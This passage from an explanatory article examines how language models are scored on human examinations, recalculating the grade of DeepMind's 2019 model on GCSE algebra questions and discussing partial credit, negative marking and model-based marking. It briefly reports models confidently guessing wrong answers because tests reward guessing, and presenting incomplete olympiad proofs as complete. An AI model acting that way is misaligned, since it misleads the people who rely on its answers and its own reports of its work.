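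According to Narayanan and Kapoor, professional examinations also give too much weight to subject knowledge and too little to practical skills, which are harder to test. Language models are best at subject knowledge, so if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a model's result will tend to overstate its ability at the job. GPT-4's bar exam result fits this, because the model did worst, compared with practising lawyers, on the essays, the part most like their work. Eric Martínez, a researcher who re-examined GPT-4's percentile, pointed this out in the New York State Bar Association's *Why ChatGPT-4’s Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*.

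Narayanan and Kapoor wanted researchers to test models on real professional tasks and to study how professionals use AI in their work. Their argument has less force for a GCSE in maths. People may take a bar exam result as evidence about legal work, but a maths grade is mainly evidence about school maths, which the papers sample directly. The argument also doesn't show how much any particular model's performance differs between exams and work, which only tests of the work can establish.

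### The proposal to stop using human tests

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, go further and argue that researchers should not treat a machine's score on any human test, whether of school subjects, intelligence or personality, as a measurement of the trait the test measures in people. They compare the practice to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, where the monitor may show a number even though the robot has no pulse.

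Their technical argument concerns measurement invariance, the requirement that a test work in the same way for different groups. In symbols:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here X is the candidate's set of answers, ξ is the ability the test should measure, g is a group, and F is the distribution of answers. The equation means that candidates with the same ability y should, on average, show the same pattern of right and wrong answers, whatever their group.

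Suppose pupils at a certain level get 90% of percentages questions and 30% of geometry questions right, while a group of models gets 30% and 90%. On a paper with six questions of each kind, both groups average 7.2 marks. On a paper with ten percentages questions and two geometry questions, the pupils average 9.6 marks and the models 4.8. So the equal totals on the first paper did not mean that the models matched the pupils in the ability that the total measures in pupils.

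Sühr and colleagues take their main example from personality tests, where a model can match people's scores for a trivial reason. People taking these tests rate statements from 1 to 5, and the scoring reverses the ratings for some statements. Someone who ticks 5 every time scores 5 on the ordinary statements and 1 on the reversed ones. If there are equal numbers of each, the average is 3, close to a typical human score. Models tuned to follow instructions have shown this pattern.

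This is good evidence about personality tests, but it doesn't necessarily apply to maths papers, where ticking the same box every time earns few marks. For school examinations, the study mainly shows that nobody should assume invariance without checking. Researchers can use data to find out whether models fail where pupils fail.

The proposed remedy is a set of tests designed for machines. Researchers would first identify the dimensions along which models differ, then write questions to measure them and check that the results predict behaviour. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, had made a similar proposal in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He pointed out that developers can study the tasks in a human intelligence test, work out a general solution and write it into a program. He therefore wanted AI researchers to use the methods of psychological testing without reusing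 the tests designed for humans.

### Tests for machines have no human scale

One reply is that a test made for machines has no human scale. A score of 80.3% on BrainBench is hard to interpret because Tang did not measure how people do on the same questions, however easy they look. *Watson & Holmes* (2026) lists the lack of consistent human baselines as a common problem with reasoning benchmarks.

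SimpleBench does have a baseline, but it comes from nine people who answered 25 questions each. If those 225 answers were independent, chance alone could move the average by about 5 percentage points either way:

1.96 × √(0.837 × 0.163 / 225) ≈ 0.048

Fable 5.1's lead of 2.9 points over people is within that margin. National examinations, by contrast, have results from many thousands of candidates.

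Researchers' own tests can also contain more mistakes than an examination board would tolerate. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports an audit of six leading physics benchmarks on which the best models had seemed to fall well short of experts. After the auditors corrected faulty questions and marking, the models were close to perfect on well-defined, homework-style problems. Davis had conceded that researchers who write tests for their own programs may favour those programs, but he expected this to distort results less than using tests meant for people. The audit suggests that he underestimated the separate risk of errors in the questions and marking.

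Test makers calibrate an examination on a defined population, such as 16-year-olds in England. Sühr and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has defined such a population for models. One public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, but many were variants of a few originals, and new models appear so quickly that any sample soon goes out of date.

The reply shows that human results are worth having and that the proposed alternative is not yet finished. It doesn't justify inferring from a model's mark that the model has the abilities of a pupil with the same mark. Researchers could also get a human scale without grades by giving new questions to a large, well-described group of people.

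### Keeping the questions and dropping the grade

As early as 2014, Davis took a position between the two camps. He would use examination questions as test material without claiming that a model had reached a particular grade. He accepted standardized tests, with the bad questions removed, as a starting point for short-answer benchmarks, and wanted to add many more questions that require everyday knowledge or combine several parts of a subject. He also wanted other kinds of tasks, such as understanding a textbook or guiding a robot.

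The Allen Institute has also followed this approach, despite the "F to A" in its report on Aristo. In 2018 its researchers published ARC, a collection of 7,787 multiple-choice science questions. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, describes the questions as coming from examinations for grades 3 to 9. The researchers sorted them by difficulty for machines, and the harder part contains only questions that two simple programs had answered wrongly. Users of ARC normally report the share of right answers, without a grade. ARC was still in use in 2026, for example in *Dispersion Loss Counteracts Embedding Condensation and Improves Generalization in Small Language Models* (2026).

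Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, defends benchmarks on theoretical grounds that support this position, though his argument isn't specific to examinations. According to Sühr and colleagues, he argues that the value of a benchmark lies in ranking models. When other researchers rebuilt two well-known image recognition tests with new pictures, the models' scores changed considerably, but their order stayed much the same. Sühr and colleagues accept benchmarks for ranking models but reject them as measurements of human traits.

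They say rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data, an important condition that commercial language models don't meet. A model that leads on chemistry questions may therefore fall behind on geometry or on next year's paper. The middle position also gives up the public's ready acceptance of results, which Davis regarded as the one serious advantage of standardized tests. A newspaper reader who learns only that a model answered 14 of 40 maths questions correctly can't tell whether that is a good result.

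## The 2019 DeepMind test and its E grade, recalculated

Saxton and colleagues wrote that 14 out of 40 (35%) was "(proportionally) equivalent" to the result of an E grade student, and a footnote links to an official table of grade boundaries. But the table does not support an E, because 35% of the marks was a C on the boundaries for the course that supplied at least 16 of the 40 questions.

### The model and its training

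The model was a Transformer, the type of neural network behind most of today's language models. It had 30 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is tiny by present standards. It was trained only on questions and answers generated by a program. For most types of question, the program chose the answer first and worked backwards because, for example, random pairs of equations rarely have whole-number solutions. One published example is to solve −42r + 27c = −1167 and 130r + 4c = 372 for r, and the answer is 4.

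Training ran for 500,000 steps of 1,024 questions each, or about half a billion questions counting repeats. The questions covered algebra, arithmetic, probability, units of measurement and some calculus. The model read each question one character at a time and wrote its answer the same way, without showing any working. It always chose the character to which it assigned the highest probability.

On new questions of the types it had trained on, the Transformer got 76% right, averaged over the types. The best of the older recurrent networks the researchers tried got 58%. An answer counted as right only if it matched the key character for character.

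### The 40 questions

As an outside check, Saxton and colleagues selected 40 questions from four public maths papers for British 16-year-olds. The papers were Edexcel's Higher tier from 2012-2013, according to a footnote. They left out questions with graphs, tables or other figures because the model could read only text. An appendix lists all 40 questions, but not which paper each came from, how many marks it carried or what the model answered.

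The researchers identify only two of the model's 14 correct answers. It solved the simultaneous equations 5x + 2y = 11 and 4x − 3y = 18, which appear in the appendix as a question about x alone (x = 3), and it continued the sequence 3, 9, 15, 21, 27. They also describe one wrong answer, a factorisation of y² − 10y + 16 for which an examiner might consider partial credit. They do not say whether they scored the exam questions character for character, as they did their own questions. This could matter for questions such as 3x² − 4x − 2 = 0, whose solutions are 1.72 and −0.387 to three significant figures. A character-for-character check would reject these decimals if the answer key held the exact form with a square root.

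The model also faced a slightly different task from the pupils. Question 3 in the appendix asks only for the factors of 2t² + 5t + 2. The original question, which appears in JustMaths' worksheet of exam questions, *16 H Factorisation* (2022), also asked pupils to explain why the expression can never be a prime number when t is a positive whole number. (It is always the product of two whole numbers greater than 1.) The model could write only short answers, so it never had to give an explanation.

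Elsewhere, the pupils had the easier task. Question 6 is to solve 2/y² + 9/y − 7 = 0. In the exam, this followed a part in which pupils solved 2x² + 9x − 7 = 0 and got 0.676 and −5.18. Edexcel's *Mark Scheme (Results)* (2012) for that paper shows the quick way to do the second part: notice that y = 1/x and take the reciprocals of the two earlier answers, giving 1.48 and −0.193. Pupils also had a calculator, while the model had none and was given the equation as a separate question.

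### What grade is 35%?

The link in the footnote leads to Edexcel's *GCSE Unit Uniform Mark Grade Boundaries* (November 2012), a table of boundaries in uniform marks for units of modular courses. On the Higher units of Mathematics B, the modular maths course, an E starts at 45% (54 marks out of 120 or 72 out of 160). E is the lowest grade on a Higher unit, so a candidate with 35% would get a U. On the Foundation units an E starts at 40%, so 35% would be an F. In every row of the table, including those for science units, an E starts at either 40% or 45%.

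Uniform marks are the wrong scale anyway. The share of questions a model answers correctly can at best estimate its share of the raw marks, which an exam board must rescale before comparing them with this table. Edexcel's boundaries for March 2013 make it possible to do the rescaling. On the first Higher unit of Mathematics B, 35% of the raw marks was 21 out of 60. A D started at 17 raw marks and a C at 28, which corresponded to 60 and 72 uniform marks. Filling in the marks between them with a straight line gives

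uniform mark = 60 + (21 − 17) / (28 − 17) × (72 − 60) ≈ 64

The same calculation gives about 63 on the second unit and 87 on the third. The total is about 215 out of 400, or 54%. A D for the whole course started at 200, so 35% of the raw marks earned a D on the modular course.

But at least 16 of the 40 questions come from a different course, Mathematics A. Questions 1 to 6 appear in Edexcel's mark scheme for the second Higher paper of November 2012. Questions 7 to 12 match the second Higher paper of March 2013, and questions 13 to 15 and 17 match that of June 2012. Mathematics A was a linear course, graded on the raw total for two papers, out of 200. Edexcel published the June 2012 boundaries in *GCSE Full Course (Linear Specification) Grade Boundary Marks* (2012) and the November boundaries in a later table of the same title (2012). The table below compares them with the March 2013 boundaries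 and those of the modular course.

| Higher tier boundaries | 35% of the marks | E from | D from | C from | B from | Grade for 35% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, June 2012 (raw) | 70 of 200 | 13 | 26 | 52 | 90 | C |
| Linear, November 2012 (raw) | 70 of 200 | 11 | 23 | 46 | 83 | C |
| Linear, March 2013 (raw) | 70 of 200 | 15 | 31 | 63 | 99 | C |
| Modular unit 1, March 2013 (raw) | 21 of 60 | 11 | 17 | 28 | 39 | D |
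| Modular unit 2, March 2013 (raw) | 21 of 60 | 12 | 18 | 29 | 40 | D |
| Modular unit 3, March 2013 (raw) | 28 of 80 | 17 | 23 | 34 | 45 | D |
| Modular units 1 and 2 (uniform) | 42 of 120 | 54 | 60 | 72 | 84 | U |
| Modular unit 3 (uniform) | 56 of 160 | 72 | 80 | 96 | 112 | U |

On the linear course, a score of 35% earned a C in all three sessions, though it was only 7 marks above the boundary in March 2013. An E went to candidates with much lower scores, from 13 to 25 marks in June 2012, 11 to 22 in November 2012 and 15 to 30 in March 2013. If each of the 40 questions counts as 5 of the 200 marks, an E corresponds to between three and six correct answers, whereas the model got 14 right.

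The dates in the footnote are also consistent with a paper from June 2013. In that session, 35% would be an E only if the D boundary was above 70 marks, more than twice as high as in any of the three sessions in the table. It would be a D only if the C boundary was above 70, and the highest C boundary in the table is 63.

Using the wrong tier would not explain the E either. On the linear Foundation papers, 70 marks earned an F in June and November 2012 and a G in March 2013. Saxton and colleagues show no calculation, and 35% is not an E in any of these tables, so it is unclear how they reached the grade. The mistake does not affect their main results, which are for the generated questions.

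The right table gives a C instead of an E, but the C needs a caveat because it still treats 14 out of 40 questions as if they were 70 out of 200 marks.

### Counting questions instead of marks

In the test every question counted the same. In the exam the first six carried between one and three marks each, according to Edexcel's mark scheme:

| Question in the test | What pupils had to do | Marks |
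|---|---|---|
| 1 | Factorise x² + 7x | 1 |
| 2 | Factorise y² − 10y + 16 | 2 |
| 3 | Factorise 2t² + 5t + 2 | 2 |
| 4 | Add (x + 1)/2 and (x + 3)/3 | 3 |
| 5 | Solve 2x² + 9x − 7 = 0 | 3 |
| 6 | Solve 2/y² + 9/y − 7 = 0 | 2 |

Suppose the model, which failed question 2, got three of these six questions right, or 50%. It would have earned 5 of the 13 marks (38%) if those three were questions 1, 3 and 6, but 8 marks (62%) if they were questions 4, 5 and 6.

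Doing this properly would require the marks for all 40 questions and a list of the ones the model got right. Assuming that all 40 had about the same mixture of marks as these six gives a rough idea of the possible error. There would then be 7 questions worth one mark, 20 worth two and 13 worth three, for a total of 86. Fourteen right answers could have earned as few as 21 marks (all the one-mark questions and seven two-mark ones) or as many as 41 (all the three-mark questions and one two-mark one). These are 24% and 48% of the total, or 49 and 95 marks when scaled to 200, which were a D and a B in June 2012.

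Neither extreme is likely. The model plausibly did better on short questions than on long ones, in which case its share of the marks was somewhat below 35% before any partial credit.

### A test of algebra only

The 40 questions are also a narrow selection. Nine involve simplifying an expression, eight expanding brackets, eight factorising an expression, and eight solving an equation or inequality. Three more involve rearranging a formula, two substituting numbers into one, and two continuing a sequence. All 40 are algebra, if sequences are included, as they normally are at school. None covers geometry, statistics or probability, although the model had trained on some probability questions, and none is set in a practical situation.

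A GCSE paper is much broader. The six questions from the November 2012 paper carried 13 of its 100 marks, and the six from March 2013 also carried 13 out of 100. For the other 87 marks in November, pupils had tasks such as drawing a pie chart, finding an angle and giving reasons, comparing fuel prices in Britain and America, and working out the volume of a pyramid.

Many of these questions needed a figure, but that was not the only reason for leaving questions out. The same exam paper asked pupils to solve 3y − 2 > 5, which is very similar to question 10 of the test (3p − 7 > 11), and to calculate √20.4 ÷ (6.2 × 0.48). Neither needs a figure. Saxton and colleagues say they "selected" the questions but don't explain how they chose among those the model could read.

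By comparing the scores "proportionally", they therefore assume that the model's 35% on selected algebra would hold for the rest of the examination, including the parts it could not read. But a pupil who leaves out every question with a diagram loses those marks.

If instead the model had earned nothing outside the six selected questions on a paper like that of November 2012, 35% of their 13 marks would have given it 4.55 marks on the paper, or about 9 out of 200 on two such papers. That was a U in all three sessions. Even all 13 marks on each paper would have given it only 26 out of 200, which was just enough for a D in June 2012 and slightly more than enough for one in November, but only an E in March 2013.

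This assumption is too harsh, because the model could probably have answered some arithmetic questions, at least if someone had rewritten them in its format. But it shows how much the grade depends on marks for questions the model was not tested on, since the same 14 correct answers can give anything from a U to a C.

Even within algebra, pupils with a C overall did not necessarily earn the same share of the marks on these 40 questions as on the whole exam. Some of the questions look easy for the Higher tier, such as expanding 4(3x + 5) or simplifying m⁵/m³, while others, such as question 6, look hard. A model that got 35% of the 40 right would be well below C grade pupils if they typically got 60%, but well above them if they typically got 20%. Researchers would need pupils' results on the same questions to settle this.

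The selection of questions may have disadvantaged the model, because its training programme included no questions on rearranging formulas, solving inequalities or simplifying algebraic fractions, which make up seven of the 40. A pupil entered for the exam would normally have studied all three. If the model failed all seven, it got 14 of the remaining 33 right, or 42%. Saxton and colleagues thought that training questions based on the exam syllabus would help.

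### How much 40 questions can establish

With another 40 questions of the same kind, the model might easily have got 11 right, or 18. One standard way to express this uncertainty is a Wilson interval, which gives a range of plausible values for the share of right answers over a very large number of similar questions. If p is the observed share, n the number of questions and z = 1.96 for a 95% interval, its limits are

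[p + z²/(2n) ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

For p = 0.35 and n = 40, the interval runs from about 22% to 50%. On the linear papers that is 44 to 101 marks out of 200, which ranges from a D to a B in each of the three sessions. On the raw boundaries of the modular units, it ranges from an E to a C. Chance alone could therefore explain an E on the modular course, though a D remains the better estimate.

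A single question could also change the grade. In March 2013 a C started at 63 marks, which corresponds to 12.6 correct answers out of 40, so the model would have kept its C with 13 correct answers and dropped to a D with 12.

A much longer test would be needed to tell the two grades apart. The model's 35% is 3.5 percentage points above that C boundary of 31.5%. To bring the margin of error down to 3.5 points, the number of questions would have to be about

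n = 1.96² × 0.35 × 0.65 / 0.035² ≈ 710

Four GCSE papers contain nowhere near 710 questions.

Even these figures are probably optimistic, because they treat the questions as independent. A model that can factorise x² + 3x − 10 can probably also factorise x² − 12x + 27, so the second question adds less information than an unrelated one would. The model's individual answers are not public, but suppose, as an illustration, that results on questions of the same type have a correlation of 0.2. With the seven types above, the 40 questions would then give only as much information as about 18 independent ones, and the interval would widen to roughly 17% to 58%. On the linear papers, even this wider interval runs from a D to a B, because those grades were so broad.

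These intervals account only for chance variation in the model's score on questions like the 40. They cannot correct for the missing geometry or for counting questions instead of marks.

### In the press

Synced, a technology news site, reported the test as an AI failing a high school maths exam. Its article omits the E grade and calls 35% "a failing grade on any high school report card". That is true on the usual American scale but not on the linear Higher papers, where 35% was enough for a C, which is in effect a pass.

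Synced also reported that all the models scored around 35% on the 40 exam questions and performed about the same overall. But Saxton and colleagues gave those questions only to the Transformer, which had beaten the other models by at least 18 percentage points on the generated questions.

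## What happens when wrong answers get no marks

Saxton and colleagues called their model's grade "disappointing" and pointed out that they had calculated it without giving any marks for plausible wrong answers. Examiners give marks for some wrong answers, so the model might have done better under real marking. How much better depends on which wrong answers earn marks and how much working the model shows.

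### How examiners credit a wrong answer

Pearson's *Mark Scheme (Results) GCSE Mathematics (Linear) 1MA0 Higher (Calculator) Paper 2H* (2012) covers the November 2012 paper that supplied the first six questions of the DeepMind test. Most of its marks are method marks (M) or accuracy marks (A), which are for a correct result that follows from a valid method. Examiners also give B marks, for example for a correct graph or a single correct fact, and C marks for clear communication. Under the general instructions, examiners should reward pupils for what they have shown they can do. If the answer on the answer line is wrong, the examiner must always check the working for marks.

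In one five-mark question, pupils had to multiply £193.86 by 3 to get £581.58, find the right discount (15%) and subtract it to get £494.34. A pupil who added the 15% instead would answer £668.82. The examiner would still give three marks: a method mark for the multiplication, a B mark for the right discount and another method mark for calculating with the percentage, even though the pupil added it.

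Some wrong answers earn marks without any working, because the answer itself shows what went wrong. On the same paper, pupils solving 3y − 2 > 5 got one of the two marks for answering 7/3 instead of y > 7/3. Question 10 in the DeepMind test, 3p − 7 > 11, is almost the same, and in March 2013 pupils who answered 6 instead of p > 6 also got one mark out of two. Another question asked for the side of a triangle, which is 32 × sin 60°, or about 27.7. A pupil whose calculator was set to radians instead of degrees would get −9.75 and still earn two of the three marks.

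Follow-through marks (ft) prevent a pupil from losing marks twice for the same mistake. Suppose a pupil solving 2x² + 9x − 7 = 0 puts +7 into the quadratic formula instead of −7 and gets −1 and −3.5 instead of 0.676 and −5.18. The examiner gives one of the three marks, because the scheme allows either sign at the first step. In the next part, 2/y² + 9/y − 7 = 0, the pupil notices that y = 1/x and answers −1 and −0.286. These values are also wrong, but the pupil gets both marks, because the second is a follow-through mark and the values follow correctly from the earlier answers. The examiner gives three marks out of five in total, whereas exact-match scoring would give none.

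(The appendix in which Saxton and colleagues list their questions has + 7 in this equation where the examination had − 7. A model that answered −1 and −3.5 would therefore have solved the equation as they printed it.)

Examiners also forgive slips that have little to do with mathematics. A pupil who reaches the right answer in the working but copies it wrongly onto the answer line gets credit for the right one. A pupil who seems to have misread a number in the question loses the accuracy marks but can keep the method marks. Many current models write pages of working, so rules like these could matter more for them than for the 2019 model, which wrote none.

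### A plausible factorisation that earns nothing

Saxton and colleagues gave one example of a plausible wrong answer. When asked to factorise y² − 10y + 16, the model wrote 1(y − 2)(y + 4). The correct answer is (y − 2)(y − 8), because −2 and −8 multiply to 16 and add to −10. The 1 in front makes no difference, and the model got one of the two brackets right.

The question was worth two marks. Under Pearson's scheme, a wrong answer earns the method mark if the brackets contain 8 and 2 with the wrong signs, as in (y + 8)(y − 2). A half-finished factorisation such as y(y − 8) − 2(y − 8) earns it too. The model wrote a 4 where the 8 belongs, so it would have got 0 out of 2.

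A mark scheme from another exam board, AQA, gives one mark on a similar question if the two numbers have either the right product or the right sum. Under that rule, (y − 4)(y − 4) would earn a mark here because −4 times −4 is 16, the right product. The model's numbers, −2 and 4, multiply to −8 and add to 2. Both results are wrong, so its answer would not earn the mark.

An answer can look close to the right one and still earn nothing. The model's two brackets differ from (y − 2)(y − 8) in two characters, a sign and a digit, and earn no marks. The answer (y + 2)(y + 8) also differs in two characters, both signs, but it earns a mark. For future questions without a single right answer, Saxton and colleagues mentioned BLEU, a measure of text overlap that researchers use to assess translations. A score based on overlap could easily treat the two answers above alike, so it would be a poor substitute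 for method marks.

Method marks would also be harder to interpret for this model than for a pupil. A pupil who writes (y + 8)(y − 2) probably looked for two numbers that multiply to 16 and then got the signs wrong, so the mark rewards a method she is likely to know. The 2019 model's near misses are weaker evidence of a method. It correctly answered "Calculate 17 * 4." with 68, but answered 69 when the researchers removed the full stop. When asked to add seven 1s, it answered 6, although it could add longer lists of much larger numbers. Saxton and colleagues suspected that their models had learnt fairly shallow tricks for many types of question.

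Anyone who wants to compare a model's total with a pupil's has to give both the same marks for the same answers. But a mark given despite a mistake is not enough to infer that the model knew the method and slipped.

### How far partial credit could raise the grade

Even without the model's individual answers, it is possible to work out how much partial credit it could have earned. Suppose that each of the 40 questions carried two marks. The 14 right answers are then worth 28 marks out of 80. If k of the 26 failures earned one mark each, the total scaled to the 200 marks of the linear course would be

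200 × (28 + k) / 80 = 70 + 2.5k

On the boundaries for the three sessions, that gives these grades:

| Failures that earned a mark | Share of marks | Marks out of 200 | June 2012 | November 2012 | March 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 70 | C | C | C |
| 6 | 42.5% | 85 | C | B | C |
| 8 | 45% | 90 | B | B | C |
| 12 | 50% | 100 | B | B | B |
| 26 | 67.5% | 135 | A | A | B |

If every failure had earned a mark, the model would have scored 135 out of 200. That would have been an A in two of the sessions and one mark short of an A in March 2013.

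This bound would be unrealistic even without the assumption of two marks per question. A candidate loses at least one mark on every failed question, so failing 26 questions leaves at most T − 26 marks, where T is the total available. With the earlier estimate of 86 marks for all 40 questions, the model could have scored at most about 70%, slightly more than in the table.

It is unrealistic to assume that every wrong answer would fall just one mark short. The only wrong factorisation that Saxton and colleagues published earns no marks, so the bound is already one mark too high. A one-mark question, such as factorising x² + 7x, has no partial credit.

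The bigger obstacle is that this model wrote only final answers. To earn the first method mark for adding (x + 1)/2 and (x + 3)/3, a pupil has to use a common denominator such as 6 and get at least one of the new numerators right. For the quadratic equation, the examiner looks for numbers substituted into the formula. A wrong final answer would rarely show either step. Only two of the six November questions, the factorisations of y² − 10y + 16 and 2t² + 5t + 2, clearly allow a mark for a wrong answer with no working. For the second, (2t + 2)(t + 1) earns a mark because it gives the right first and last terms when multiplied out.

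If that pattern held for the other 34 questions, about a third of them would offer a mark for certain wrong answers, and the model would have earned it only by giving one of those answers. It would probably have picked up a few marks this way. Six more marks would have raised its grade from a C to a B in November 2012. It could have gained that many from partial credit, but a C remains more likely, and an A is practically out of the question.

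For a model that shows its working, the difference could be much larger. Two models with the same number of right answers might differ by a grade or more if one makes small slips late in otherwise correct solutions and the other cannot start the problems it gets wrong.

### Right answers that earn few marks or none

Exact-match scoring can also be too generous. Under the instructions for the November 2012 paper, examiners give no marks for a correct answer if the working clearly shows an incorrect method. For example, a pupil who shows that they simplified 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the two 6s would get no marks, even though 1/4 is correct.

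Leaving out the working can lose a pupil just as many marks. In one question on the paper, pupils had to solve x³ − 10x = 100 by trial and improvement, which means trying values of x until the result is close enough. Three of the four marks were for correctly worked trials. The fourth was for the answer, 5.4, but pupils could get it only if they had earned at least one of the other three, so a pupil who wrote only 5.4 got no marks.

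Another question gave the price of fuel in Britain and America and asked where it was cheaper. A guess has an even chance of being right, but the examiner gives none of the four marks for "America" on its own, because the mark for the conclusion requires both method marks. The first part of the trial-and-improvement question can't be scored by exact match, because it gave pupils the equation and asked them to show that it was correct.

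Two more marks were for written reasons, one for naming the angle rules behind an answer of 19° and one for the explanation missing from question 3 of the DeepMind test. Altogether, a candidate who gave correct final answers and nothing else would have lost at least 12 of the 100 marks. That candidate could still have scored up to 88%, and 84% was enough for an A* in March 2013, so this error alone need not change a strong model's grade.

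It hardly affects the DeepMind test either. The scheme allows full marks for the solution alone on a linear equation, and a correct factorisation needs no working shown, so the 14 right answers would probably have earned all or nearly all of their marks.

### Final answers and full proofs

The gap is much wider in competitions that ask for proofs. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, gave leading models the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad shortly after the contest. Human experts marked each solution out of 7 points, with partial credit, as in the real competition. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 25%, and every other model scored below 5%.

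These models had looked far stronger on the AIME, an earlier round of the American competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 and the working earns no marks. On contests of this kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro was comparable to the best human competitors.

The faults the experts found help explain the difference. The models often generalized from a pattern in a few small cases without proving that it always held. If the pattern is real, this earns full marks in a final-answer contest but little in an olympiad, where proving the pattern is usually most of the problem. Human contestants also tend to know when they have failed to solve a problem, whereas the models nearly always presented their solutions as complete.

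Marking rules don't account for the whole gap, since olympiad problems are also harder than AIME problems. To isolate the effect of marking, researchers would have to mark the same solutions twice, once for the final answer alone and once for the full argument.

In July 2025, four months after the American olympiad, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad with complete written proofs. Both models scored 35 points out of 42, the threshold for a gold medal. The competition's coordinators marked Google's solutions, and former medallists marked OpenAI's. Writing full proofs is no longer a general weakness of the strongest models, but a high score for final answers still doesn't show that a particular model's arguments are sound.

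### When wrong answers cost marks

A GCSE pupil never loses marks for a wrong answer, so it always pays to write something. Other examinations discourage guessing by deducting marks. On one type of question in India's JEE Advanced, candidates choose one of four options. They get 3 marks for the right option, lose 1 for a wrong one and get 0 for a blank. A candidate whose chance of being right is p can expect

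3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1

marks from answering. This is zero for a blind guess (p = 1/4) and positive for anyone who can rule out even one option.

The same rule would have cut the model's score on the DeepMind test from 35% to 13%, because its 14 right answers would have earned 42 marks and its 26 wrong answers would have lost 26, leaving 16 out of 120. It would have kept its 35% if it had left those 26 questions blank. A penalty therefore makes the score depend partly on whether the candidate can tell which of its answers are likely to be wrong.

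In *Have LLMs Advanced Enough?*, Arora, Singh and Mausam (2023) introduced JEEBench, a set of 515 problems from past JEE Advanced papers, and tested whether models could judge when to leave a question blank. The best model they tried, GPT-4, scored below 40% and could not judge when the risk of a penalty made a question worth skipping. They got better decisions by asking it the same question several times, taking its most common answer, and leaving the question blank if too few attempts agreed. GPT-4's answers thus contained some information about their own reliability, which the model did not use when it was only given the marking rules.

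In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that scoring without penalties for wrong answers is one reason why models state falsehoods confidently. Most well-known tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that always guesses will therefore score at least as well as an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know" when unsure. Developers want high scores, so they have reason to prefer the model that guesses.

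OpenAI, where Kalai works, published a striking example alongside the paper. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, two of its models had these results:

| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5 thinking mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

Under the usual scoring, o4-mini is slightly ahead of the newer model, even though it was wrong nearly three times as often. Deducting just one twentieth of a mark for each wrong answer would put the newer model ahead, and deducting a full mark would give o4-mini −51 and the newer model −4.

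Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model in advance how confident it should be before it answers. If the threshold is t, a right answer gets 1 mark, a blank gets 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). A model that is right with probability p can then expect to gain from answering only if

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0, that is, if p > t

For a confidence threshold of 75%, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 marks, and for 90% it is 9. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that existing tests should adopt such rules, because adding a few tests of honesty would do little while the most prominent tests still reward guessing.

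The argument about incentives is convincing, but it doesn't justify using penalties when comparing a model with GCSE pupils. The pupils sat the exam without penalties, so they also had reason to guess. If researchers deducted marks from the model alone, the grade boundaries would no longer apply to its score. Penalties also make scores depend on both knowledge and willingness to take risks, so a cautious pupil can score lower than a bolder one who knows no more. The American SAT stopped deducting a quarter of a mark for each wrong answer in 2016.

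A better approach is to grade the model by the examination's own rules and report its wrong answers and blanks separately. A teacher who sees a blank knows that the pupil was stuck, but a model's grade doesn't show whether it left the other questions blank or answered them confidently and wrongly. Anyone who plans to rely on the model's answers needs to know which.

### Who marks the scripts

Method marks need someone to read the working, and exam boards put a good deal of effort into making their examiners read it the same way. According to AQA's *GCSE Mathematics 8300/2H Higher Tier Paper 2 Calculator Mark scheme* (2024), the lead writer of the paper prepares the scheme and a panel of subject teachers considers it alongside the questions. Everyone who will mark the paper then takes part in a standardisation event, where they can still amend the scheme to cover the answers pupils gave.

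A mark scheme is therefore partly a record of how pupils go wrong. There is a line for answers calculated in radians by mistake because examiners know that pupils do this. Nobody amends the scheme to cover the mistakes of models. A researcher who marks a model's script will eventually find a wrong answer that no pupil would give and have to decide alone how many marks it earns, and another researcher may decide differently.

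Employing examiners, as ByteDance did for the gaokao, is also slow and expensive. Another language model could do the marking instead, and researchers have begun to check how well that works on school examinations. A benchmark from June 2026 contains 32,534 GCSE responses, each marked by two people, so it can be used to measure how often human markers agree. If they give the same mark to 80% of the answers, a model that agrees with one of them 80% of the time is doing about as well as a second person would. With only one set of marks, the model would appear to be wrong 20% of the time.

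Agreement between model and human markers is not enough if the disagreements all go the same way. In May 2026 a study of physics answers found that models marked too generously. In Petrov and colleagues' earlier olympiad test, two models marking the proofs gave up to 20 times as many points as the human experts. Those models date from early 2025, and better models should mark more accurately, but the physics result suggests that the tendency to be too generous had not disappeared.

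Consistent generosity distorts a total score more than random marking errors do, because it doesn't average out. If a marker's random errors are independent and have a spread of 0.4 marks per question, the spread over 40 questions is √40 × 0.4, or about 2.5 marks. A marker who is also too generous by an average of 0.2 marks per question adds 8 marks to the total. If each question is worth two marks, as assumed above, 8 marks out of 80 is equivalent to 20 out of 200. That would raise the DeepMind model's score from 70 to 90 out of 200, which in June 2012 was the difference between a C and a B.

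Researchers can correct for this by having people mark a random sample of the same answers and subtracting the average difference. The sample has to include answers from every model being compared, since a marker may be more generous to fluent, confident working than to a pupil's crossed-out attempts.

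## Percentiles, pass marks and scaled scores on whole papers

Researchers interpret a model's total mark on a whole paper by comparing it with the exam board's grade boundaries or with the marks of people who sat the same exam. A percentile can depend heavily on the comparison group. The same bar exam score put OpenAI's GPT-4 at about the 90th percentile of one group of candidates and the 45th of another.

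### The official boundary

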